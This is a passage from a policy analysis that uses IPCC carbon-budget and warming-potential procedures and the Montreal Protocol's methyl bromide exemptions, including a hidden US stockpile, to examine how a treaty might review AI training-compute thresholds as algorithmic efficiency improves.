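A year later the Synthesis Report included a table of carbon budgets for different temperatures. Some developing countries wanted figures for 1.5 °C, which few studies had examined. The authors worked them out from model runs designed for higher temperatures, and Lahn reports that they included these weakly supported numbers because they feared the countries would otherwise oppose the whole table. The table also compared the budgets with the much larger amount of carbon in fossil fuels. Governments accepted this comparison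 too, and some of the scientists wondered whether Saudi Arabia had missed it.

The carbon budget has never become a treaty limit. The Paris Agreement does not set one or divide one among countries, although its aim of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century reflects the finding that net emissions must reach zero. IPCC authors changed the quantity that governments argued about without telling them which limit to choose. A threshold review would have similar influence if its authors could decide whether to report training compute alone or add the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

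### The review of the 2 °C limit

The European Union had proposed the 2 °C limit, and many developing countries wanted 1.5 °C or even 1 °C. When governments adopted 2 °C in 2010, they agreed to review it and to consider 1.5 °C in the first review, between 2013 and 2015.

For the 2013–2015 review, governments set up a structured expert dialogue under the UNFCCC, outside the IPCC. The UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) describes five meetings between June 2013 and February 2015, in which governments asked more than 70 experts, 30 of them from the IPCC, about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers. When governments asked whether they could track progress through partial temperature limits for each decade, the IPCC's experts advised against it because natural swings in temperature could mislead them, and suggested using emissions instead.

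At the first meeting, Christopher Field, an IPCC co-chair, explained that science could not set the limit because deciding what counts as dangerous interference with the climate involves value judgements. Governments have to decide which impacts to avoid, in what kind of future world, with what probability, and for whom.

The two officials who ran the dialogue then wrote a report with ten messages. They proposed treating 2 °C as a "defence line", with less warming preferable, and rejected the idea that it was a "guardrail" below which everyone would be safe. The evidence on 1.5 °C was weaker, they wrote, but governments "may wish to take a precautionary route" and aim as far below 2 °C as possible. An IPCC summary, which governments must approve line by line, could hardly have gone that far, but the two officials spoke only for themselves. They added that experts' views in the dialogue should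 not take precedence over the IPCC's findings.

The report came out in May 2015, and governments discussed it in Bonn the next month. According to Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015), Saudi Arabia and others sidelined an agreement to pass the report's conclusions to the group negotiating the Paris Agreement. The network campaigns for stricter climate policy, so its account is partisan, but the obstruction it describes resembles what happened to the 1.5 °C report in the same treaty body four years later.

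The closing decision of the Paris conference in December 2015, set out in the UNFCCC's *The 2013−2015 review* (2015), only "takes note" of the structured expert dialogue (SED) and its ten messages. It then sets the goal of holding warming "well below 2 °C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The words "well below 2 °C" also appear in the last of the ten messages. The UNFCCC's *Summary of the SED* says that governments discussed whether the risks were unacceptably high and "made a political choice".

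The dialogue probably made that choice easier to defend, but its timing does not prove that it caused the new goal. Many countries had wanted 1.5 °C before the dialogue began, and governments chose the number before the IPCC had assessed it in its special report. A treaty body that feared a compute limit was too loose could likewise lower it on thin evidence and ask for a full assessment afterwards. It would probably meet more resistance than the Paris goal did, because that goal is collective and lets each country set its own emissions target.

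### Global warming potentials

A tonne of methane warms the planet more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but for a much shorter time. To add the two together, governments multiply each gas by a conversion factor called its global warming potential, which compares its effect with that of carbon dioxide over a fixed period, normally 100 years. The result is an amount of carbon dioxide equivalent:

emissions of the gas × its factor = carbon dioxide equivalent

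The IPCC's 100-year factor for methane was 21 in the Second Assessment, 25 in the Fourth and 28 in the Fifth. A country that emits a million tonnes of methane reports 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent under the Second Assessment's factor and 28 million under the Fifth's.

Countries do not have to use new IPCC factors until governments adopt them in a treaty body. The adoption dates in the following table come from the UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, and each lag is the number of calendar years from the IPCC report that supplied the values to their adoption.

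| IPCC assessment | Published | Where governments adopted its values | Adopted | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1995 | Developed countries' reports (optional) | 1996 | 1 |
| Second | 1995 | Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 2 |
| Second | 1995 | Developing countries' reports | 2002 | 7 |
| Fourth | 2007 | Kyoto Protocol, second period | 2011 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2007 | Developed countries' annual inventories | 2013 | 6 |
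| Fifth | 2013 | Reports under the Paris Agreement | 2018 | 5 |
| Fifth | 2013 | All reports under the UNFCCC | 2022 | 9 |

Even more time passed before countries had to apply the values. Developed countries switched their inventories to the Fourth Assessment's values in 2015, eight years after publication. The 2022 decision gave countries until the end of 2024 to start using the Fifth Assessment's values, which were eleven years old by then. Governments never adopted the Third Assessment's values. In 2002, a year after that assessment came out, they were still writing the 1995 values into new rules.

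The newest factors, which the IPCC published in 2021, are also awaiting government agreement. The IPCC presented them to governments at a workshop in June 2023 (UNFCCC, 2023). Governments plan to return to the subject in 2027 and have until 2028 to consider whether an update is needed. Under the Paris Agreement, values from a later assessment apply only once governments have agreed on them (UNFCCC, 2022).

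Much of the delay came from waiting for other talks. In 2016 the treaty's technical body postponed the subject until 2017 because another group was drafting the accounting rules for the Paris Agreement, and in 2017 it postponed the subject again, until 2019. Even after governments adopted the Fifth Assessment's values in 2018, they needed another decision in 2021 to settle which methane value they had meant.

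Changing the factors often would also make emissions totals harder to compare over time, and a country that has accepted a target does not want its methane to count for more partway through the target period.

The factors also involve a choice that science cannot settle. A period shorter than 100 years would give methane more weight. Another measure, the global temperature potential, compares the gases by their effect on temperature at a chosen date. In Stockholm, Brazil opposed the draft text on these measures and called the issue one of the most important in the assessment for its delegation, because the measures had different policy implications. The experts in the 2 °C review said that the best measure depends partly on the policy goal.

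### A standard for counting emissions

The IPCC comes closest to writing a technical standard in its guidelines for national greenhouse gas inventories. The guidelines explain how countries should estimate their emissions but don't set limits on them, so they can be detailed and still neutral about policy.

The Panel adopts the overview chapter of the guidelines but only accepts the rest, so it requires the cover to describe the report as accepted "but not approved in detail".

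The Panel's acceptance does not make the guidelines binding. The Panel accepted the current set in 2006, but it was 2013 before the UNFCCC decided to require them for developed countries' inventories, starting in 2015. The same decision brought in the Fourth Assessment's conversion factors.

A panel on compute could write similar guidelines for counting training FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to have an older model generate its training data. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 if both count, which puts the model above a limit of 10^25, but it falls below the limit if only the training run counts. Companies would dispute such a rule, but the panel could defend its answer on technical grounds, such as how much the generated data improved the model. Governments could also endorse the guidelines without a line-by-line session, which would save time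 and leave less room for bargaining over single words.

### Estimates, options and the choice of a limit

An IPCC-like panel could tell governments that capability X now needs Y FLOP, and set out several possible limits with the consequences of each, much as the Stockholm text did for carbon. The next table illustrates this with the eight-month halving time and its 95 per cent confidence interval. It treats the interval as a range of probabilities, with a 2.5 per cent chance that the true rate lies beyond each end, and ignores every other source of drift.

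| New limit after two years, starting from 10^25 FLOP | Chance that it is low enough to hold capability constant |
|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^23 | 97.5% |
| 1.25 × 10^24 | 50% |
| 3.1 × 10^24 | 2.5% |

Another body would have to choose one row from the table, which contains no recommendation. To do so, it would need to answer the kind of questions that Field put to governments about the climate, such as what chance of failure to accept. It could not keep all three numbers in the text, as the Stockholm delegates did.

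### Does separation protect the science?

The case for separating estimates from recommended limits is that authors can defend an estimate with evidence, whereas a recommended limit would also depend on their views about risk. Opponents of the limit could then discredit the estimate by attacking the authors as campaigners. Separation also lets a government accept a finding without committing to a policy. This seems to have helped in Stockholm. Once the text no longer appeared to choose a level of risk for governments, they could agree to a carbon budget that several of them disliked.

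The protection is only partial, because governments can see what a finding implies. They fought over the carbon budget even though nobody had proposed to make it binding. Authors also produced the Synthesis Report's 1.5 °C figures on a weak basis to keep the support of delegations. A panel on compute might face the same pressure if a government asked for the FLOP needed for a capability that nobody had measured. Keeping the limit out of the report would not remove the temptation to supply an answer, but it would give the authors a principled reason to refuse the most political requests.

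### The second delay

The case against separation is that a second body adds delay. Delay did little harm with global warming potentials because they change slowly. The methane factor rose by a third in the 18 years between the Second and Fifth Assessments, so a country still using the oldest value would understate its methane by a quarter. A fixed compute limit would go out of date much faster. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the limit would be 64 times too high after four years, the time governments took to bring the Fourth Assessment's factors into the Kyoto Protocol. After nine years, the longest lag in the table of factors, it would be more than 11,000 times too high.

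The review of the 2 °C limit was quicker, partly because it overlapped with the IPCC's assessment. Governments began questioning experts before the IPCC had approved the first volume of the Fifth Assessment, and considered each volume as it came out. They decided about 13 months after the last volume came out. A treaty body reviewing compute could likewise start considering its options while the panel was still checking its estimate. But 13 months would still be long enough for a fixed limit to become about three times too high.

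If the limit automatically followed the panel's latest estimate, the second decision would not be needed. If the Paris Agreement had a rule like this for global warming potentials, the 2021 values might already be in use.

But if a halving time in an appendix changed a compute limit automatically, governments would have a reason to fight over parts of a report that they now leave to the authors, and they would probably read the appendix as closely as the summary. The Fifth Assessment's factors are in an appendix to a chapter, which governments did not have to approve line by line. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the working group accepted the underlying report in Stockholm "without discussion", after four days and nights of argument over the summary. Governments could let the appendix through because they would have another chance to decide whether to use the factors.

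## The Montreal Protocol's technical panel and confidential industry data

A compute limit that automatically followed an efficiency estimate would depend on the evidence behind that estimate, much of which belongs to AI companies. The IPCC's rules on sources would exclude most of it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, has a technical panel that includes people with ties to the industries it assesses. Even so, governments spent years deciding how much of one pesticide to allow without knowing how much American companies had in storage.

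### What IPCC authors may cite

The IPCC tells authors to prioritize peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutions if the chapter team has checked the reports' quality. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of scientific results are not acceptable sources, and newspapers and magazines generally aren't either. An author who wants to use an unpublished document must send a copy to the working group's support staff, and the co-chairs must give it to any reviewer who requests it during the review.

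These rules suit climate science because public institutions produce most of the measurements and model runs, and researchers build their careers by publishing. In AI, a company's best evidence on training efficiency is a trade secret. Anyone with relevant expertise can register as an IPCC reviewer, so a company that gave the authors its training logs would have to expect a rival's engineer to request them. Authors could not cite an engineer who told them privately that her team had halved its training costs. They would also have to decide whether an announcement on a developer's website counted as a blog post or an industry report.

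### Who sits on the ozone panel

The Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on whether users can replace a harmful chemical and at what cost. Its terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, call for 18 to 22 members, about half of them from developing countries, supported by committees of about 20 people who specialise in particular chemicals or uses. Governments nominate members and appoint them for up to four years, but members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies.

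People with ties to industry can join the panel. Members must declare jobs, consultancies, shares and patents, but a declared interest does not automatically exclude anyone. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* publishes the declarations. Ray Gluckman, a British refrigeration consultant, reports working for trade associations and individual companies as well as public bodies. Bella Maranion, one of the three co-chairs, works full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The panel's terms bar current government representatives, and she declares that she does not develop significant policy positions for Protocol meetings.

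Members update their declarations of interest every year. They may withhold details to protect commercial secrets, but must then say so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. If consultation doesn't settle a conflict of interest, the panel can remove a member from a defined area of work by a three-quarters vote. The other members may still ask that person questions about it.

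The ozone panel admits no observers to its meetings and shows its drafts and working materials only to members and people they designate. A company can therefore give the panel a confidential figure without making it available to every reviewer, though the panel's terms do not require companies to provide such figures.

The technical panel's committees work by consensus and record minority views, and the panel forwards their reports with only agreed editorial and factual corrections. Governments can reject the advice, but they do not approve the text line by line and have no session for rewriting it. The Protocol's expert panels publish full assessments every four years, according to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The technical panel also reports annually and can set up temporary groups, normally for up to a year, to answer specific requests.

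### From a request to an exemption

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before they plant strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but governments can agree on exemptions for "critical" uses. An applicant must show that it has no feasible alternative, that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, and that existing stocks cannot meet the need.

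The Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* sets a yearly timetable. Governments apply by 24 January. The methyl bromide committee sends them questions in early March and meets in April, and its recommendations come out in mid-May. Applicants can contest them over the summer, and the final report follows in early October, in time for the governments' annual meeting. Applicants bear the burden of proof, but the committee has to explain any cut and cite evidence that an alternative works in similar circumstances.

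Canada requested 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2025 for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). Concerns about groundwater ruled out the main alternative fumigants, and the nursery had struggled to expand soilless methods. The committee recommended the full amount. Governments approved it, minus any available stocks, and noted Canada's promise not to apply for 2026 (the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*).

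The committee can recommend a tonnage, even though the ozone panel may not recommend policy, because governments agreed on the criteria beforehand. A compute treaty could also set criteria in advance. If it required a 97.5 per cent chance of holding capability constant, a panel could calculate the new limit after two years (2.5 × 10^23 FLOP on the assumptions used earlier) and recommend it. Governments would have made the political choice when they set the percentage.

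### The hidden stockpile

The American request for 2008 was much harder to judge. On 24 January 2006 the United States asked for 6,415 tonnes, a quarter of its 1991 baseline, according to *2008 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. Other governments needed to know how much methyl bromide American companies already had. The EPA had collected the figures since 2003, but the companies claimed the figures were confidential. When Norway asked about stocks at a meeting in December 2005, an expert from the committee replied that governments had not provided the information. Switzerland reserved its position on the quantities for 2007 for the same reason, according to *7th Conference of the Parties to the Vienna Convention*.

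The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued the US government for the data in 2004. The EPA released the figures in September 2006, after chemical companies dropped lawsuits to keep them private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Has Been Stockpiling Banned Pesticide*. The EPA's notice (2006) gave only the total held by all companies, which was 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004 and 9,974 tonnes a year later, more than one and a half times the request for 2008.

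The Protocol's own accounts showed a much smaller stock. On the exemption form, the United States reported 443 tonnes on hand at the end of 2005, while the full inventory was more than 22 times as large. The reported figure covered only what growers had not used of the 7,613 tonnes acquired under that year's exemption, and left out everything companies had stored before.

Drusilla Hufford of the EPA told the Los Angeles Times that growers needed a "cushion" in case production stopped, and that the stockpile was shrinking by about 20 per cent a year. NRDC's David Doniger thought a couple of months' supply was enough. He said hiding the stockpile had kept other countries from insisting that the United States use it first.

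Governments first had the figures when they met in New Delhi that autumn. The table, based on the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's records, compares what the United States requested with what governments approved.

| Year of use | Requested (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 11% |
| 2006 | 9,386 | 8,082 | 14% |
| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 9% |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 17% |
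| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 14% |

The cut for 2008 was the largest of the five, but not by much, and the committee also reduces requests for other reasons, such as the spread of alternatives. The disclosure may have had more effect on where the gas came from. The EPA eventually authorised 4,813.5 tonnes for 2008. A little over 3,000 tonnes of this would be newly produced or imported (PCT's *EPA authorizes critical uses of methyl bromide for 2008*), and the rest had to come from stocks.

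The treaty still requires stock reports only from governments that apply for exemptions. The committee thinks about 1,000 tonnes may be unreported, which is about 350 times Canada's exemption for 2025.

The American request took a little over nine months from application to decision, about as long as the fast threshold review sketched earlier, so an annual expert review is feasible. But the US government negotiated three years of exemptions knowing a figure that other governments did not. A government with large AI companies could have the same advantage in a threshold review.

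### Tightening a limit by majority vote

Governments can use an adjustment to tighten the schedule for a chemical that the Protocol already controls. Adjustments take effect automatically, without a new agreement. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify, and ratification can take years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2006) notes that only 116 of the 190 parties had ratified the Beijing Amendment seven years after its adoption.

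Article 2 of the Protocol requires that governments receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet, and that they first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notification. In practice, governments have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out risks being outvoted.

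The procedure does not prevent deadlock. In New Delhi, governments failed to agree on a Canadian proposal for an adjustment. They had also needed extraordinary meetings in 2004 and 2005 to settle methyl bromide exemptions, which are not adjustments. National courts may also limit the force of governments' decisions. In August 2006 an American appeals court rejected NRDC's challenge to the EPA's exemptions because certain decisions under the Protocol do not have the force of law in the United States, according to Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006), the law firm that represented the producers and importers.

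A compute treaty could treat a lower limit as an adjustment and use amendments only for new kinds of control, such as a limit on the compute that finished models use. The Protocol's two six-month periods would be too long because, with an eight-month halving time, a limit that was right when proposed would be 2.8 times too high when it took effect a year later. The voting rule would stop one or two governments from blocking a lower limit, but the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that let other countries outvote them.

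### Industry influence

In New Delhi, Greenpeace complained that chemical companies had "inordinate influence" over the Protocol. It wanted committees of independent experts with no financial connection to the chemical industry, so that alternatives would get a fair hearing.

Governments have relied on disclosure instead, adopting new guidelines at the same meeting and replacing them in 2012 with the current rules. They have also asked for methyl bromide experts with practical, first-hand experience, and many people with that experience will have worked for growers, fumigation firms or chemical suppliers. In their decision on Canada's request, governments called the panel's reports "science-based, independent and robust", but they are not neutral judges because they appoint its members.

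The Protocol's record gives some support to this approach. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral et al., 2018) calls the ozone regime a rare success in international environmental politics. But it finds that the design of an advisory committee is seldom decisive, and that treaties work best where political conflict is low and scientific certainty is high. AI involves more political conflict and less scientific certainty than ozone, so copying the panel would not reproduce its results.

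Greenpeace's remedy would not have solved the stockpile problem. Even a committee with no industry members would have lacked the American figures, because the companies and the EPA were withholding them.

### What a threshold review would need to see

To estimate how much less compute a given capability now requires, reviewers would need at least four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Why it matters | What outsiders usually have |
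|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Allows a comparison of equally capable models | Figures from some developers, estimates for the rest |
| Efficiency experiments | Separate better algorithms from bigger budgets | Published papers, which leave out secret methods |
| Training data | May explain a gain credited to algorithms | General descriptions |
| Post-training methods | Can add capability for little extra compute | General descriptions and tests of finished models |

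The notices that European law requires for models above its threshold do not give outsiders the underlying data.

Independent researchers fill some of the gaps by inference. For many language models, training compute is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes in training. Suppose an outsider guesses that a model has 300 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true total could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^25, so the outsider cannot tell whether the run broke a limit of 10^25.

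Reviewers can estimate training compute more accurately from hardware records. If they know how many chips a company used and for how long, the main uncertainty is what share of the chips' theoretical speed the training run achieved. If they can narrow that share to between 30 and 50 per cent, the highest estimate is only 1.7 times the lowest.

The halving time is harder to estimate. Its published confidence interval doesn't account for methods that companies keep secret. If the best company is well ahead of the literature, even a perfect estimate of the published trend will produce a limit that is too high for that company.

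### Three ways to use secret data

A review could send a few cleared experts into the companies to read training logs and question staff. The experts would sign confidentiality agreements and publish only their conclusions. This would give the review the best information, but outsiders would have to take the conclusions on trust. Governments would also disagree over the choice of experts. The American government might refuse to let a Chinese researcher examine an American company's logs, and China would probably do the same in return. If the experts all came from the country they were inspecting, other governments would have little reason to believe them.

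Company engineers would not have to be authors. Under the ozone panel's rules, a member excluded from a topic can still answer questions about it. Engineers could likewise answer questions in a threshold review, while people with no stake in the limit write the conclusions.

Companies could also submit figures to a secretariat that publishes only the combined result, much as the EPA did with methyl bromide. NRDC could then compare the total stockpile with growers' needs without learning what any one company held. Efficiency data would be harder to combine. If three companies reported halving times of 5, 8 and 11 months, the average would be 8, but a limit that fell at that rate would be about 3.5 times too high for the fastest company after two years. Publishing the shortest time would solve this but expose one company's figure, and its rivals could probably guess whose it was.

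Outsiders would also have to trust the submissions. A company that wanted a looser limit could report slow progress, and only an audit would catch it. Even an accurate figure can mislead if the form contains the wrong question, as the 443-tonne figure did. The treaty would have to define exactly what companies must report and let auditors check it.

Replication would be the easiest approach for outsiders to trust. Reviewers would train small models with an old method and a new one, then compare how much compute each needed to reach the same test score. If the old method took 4 × 10^21 FLOP and the new one 10^21, the compute needed would have halved twice. If the methods were 16 months apart, the halving time would be eight months. The two runs together would use 0.05 per cent of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run, and anyone with the code and a modest cluster could repeat them.

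The weakness is scale, because the larger test run is 2,500 times smaller than a run at the limit, and some methods may save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Critics could reasonably say the experiment had measured the wrong thing. Replication also covers only methods the reviewers know about. If a company disclosed a secret method and the review published it so that others could check the result, every developer could use it, which would immediately loosen the limit.

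These methods would work better together. Reviewers could estimate the halving time from published methods and open experiments, while cleared experts measured only how far the leading company was ahead of the literature. The review would publish that lead as a number of months, without naming the company or describing its methods. Outsiders would still have to trust the number, but they could calculate its effect on the limit. If the halving time were eight months, a four-month lead would lower the limit by 29 per cent and an eight-month lead would halve it.

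## Stating algorithmic efficiency in IPCC confidence language

Threshold reviewers would have to tell governments how far to trust their estimate, whatever data they obtained. IPCC authors do this with a fixed vocabulary for confidence and likelihood. In that vocabulary, the research on algorithmic efficiency supports a firm statement that the compute needed for a given capability is falling, but a much weaker one about the rate of decline, on which a compute limit depends.

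### From evidence to likelihood

Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research produce consistent results.

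The authors then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. They have no formula for this, so two teams could reach different levels from the same ratings. The levels do not correspond to probabilities. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report only those two ratings, without assigning a confidence level. They should reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern and explain why they included them.

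IPCC authors assign likelihood last, and only if they can support a probability with statistics, model results or expert judgement. If they know only a quantity's direction of change or order of magnitude, they give a level of confidence where they can. If they know a range, they attach a probability to it when possible. They should state the probability of an event or publish a full distribution only if their confidence in it is high or very high. The likelihood scale is as follows:

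| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 99 per cent chance is also "likely". Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

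Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that new estimates stay too close to old ones. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before discussion starts. A threshold review would need this precaution because all its authors would arrive knowing the eight-month figure.

Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with frequentist statistics and others with Bayesian statistics, which define probability differently. He concludes that the IPCC's likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to some method. This ambiguity may do little harm in a climate report, but a treaty that turned a percentage into a compute limit would have to specify the method, because a different method could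 produce a different limit.

### How readers understand the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of whether the public understands these terms as IPCC authors intend. The test drew almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each conveyed. They were randomly assigned to see either the original sentences with the IPCC's table of definitions or versions with the numbers beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

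| Term | Estimates within the IPCC's range, words and table | Estimates within the IPCC's range, numbers beside words |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Readers in every sample interpreted the probabilities as closer to 50 per cent than intended. Printing the numbers raised the overall share of correct readings from 27 to 40 per cent, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study. It also made readings more alike across languages, which matters for a text that governments negotiate in several languages. But most people shown "greater than 90%" still gave an estimate outside that range.

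The other remedy is to change the definitions. Budescu and another team asked people what the four terms meant in daily use, and derived new cut-off points from the American answers. About 40 per cent of the Australian and British estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 per cent under the IPCC's definitions. Part of the gain probably comes from widening the ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely", which Budescu considers much too narrow. He recommends that the IPCC print a range whenever it uses one of the terms, and let authors narrow it where the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)".

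The participants were members of the public. Delegates in a plenary can ask the authors what they mean, but the legislators who would have to ratify a compute limit can't. If they read "very likely" as 70 per cent, they would underrate a warning that the limit was too loose. A threshold review should therefore print its numbers, which the formula for the limit requires anyway.

### The 2024 estimate

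The eight-month halving time comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose authors gathered test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. The prediction error, L, falls as a model gains parameters, N, and training data, D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. They then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more in later years, to represent better algorithms. If the effective number of parameters doubles every T_N months and the effective amount of data every T_D months, the halving time h for compute follows from

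1/h = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. The best estimate of h was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the model, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Developers improved their algorithms and increased their budgets at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate in the data. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain when extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, but nothing in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The estimate also covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that make the model better at reasoning or following instructions.

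Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he uses updated data to calculate a new interval, in which the compute needed falls by a factor of between 1.5 and 64 a year. If G is the annual factor, the halving time is 12/log₂(G) months, so the new interval runs from 2 to about 20 months. Ho also accepts that a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill may be "devastating". The model assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and dropping that assumption could make the rate as much as nine times slower. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6 times a year, which gives a halving time of 12 to 4.6 months.

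### Newer estimates

Later work uses tests closer to what people want from AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It also estimates k, the rate at which capability rises with training compute when the software stays the same. If better software adds Δb to capability in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The paper's central estimates, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a factor of about 6. But the estimate of k comes from only twelve models, four in each of three generations of the LLaMA family. Using the second generation alone gives a factor of 4, and using the third alone gives 20.

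*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how strongly METR's time horizons respond to training compute and attributes the remaining growth to algorithms. METR measures time horizons on finished models, so that remainder includes gains from post-training.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, but rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments on the post called this spread a sign that the method was unreliable. He still agreed that 3-fold was too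 low for catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year for one score.

The lowest figures come from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* retrained small models with old and new methods. Most of the improvements tested were minor, adding up to less than a 10-fold gain. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to typical compute budgets in 2023 gives a factor of 352. A related study, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimates progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

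| Source | What it measures | Annual fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 18 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from experiments | 2.1× | 11 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
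| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | METR time horizons | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | Matching an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because followers know it can be done and may train on the first model's outputs. A treaty needs the catch-up rate if it aims to stop more developers from reaching an existing capability, and the slower rate at the frontier if it aims to keep everyone below one that nobody has reached.

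Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months describe three different processes. One of them concerns the cost of running models, not training them. An IPCC author who counted these as independent lines of evidence would rate the agreement too high.

Better data may explain more of the efficiency gain than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a small experiment from September 2026, compared their contributions since 2019, and on a naive reading of its results, most of the progress came from data. The distinction doesn't matter for the compute threshold, because a developer can get under it as easily by filtering text more carefully as by using a better algorithm.

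The finding about scale matters more because, if most of the gain came from methods that work better in larger runs, developers held below a fixed limit could not count on repeating it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that the measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models seems to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no improvement after an initial doubling when compared with an ordinary transformer. The evidence for all this is thin, because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results rely on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

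### Is training compute a good guide to risk?

Even an exact halving time would be of little use if training compute were a poor guide to danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it a problematic assumption that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

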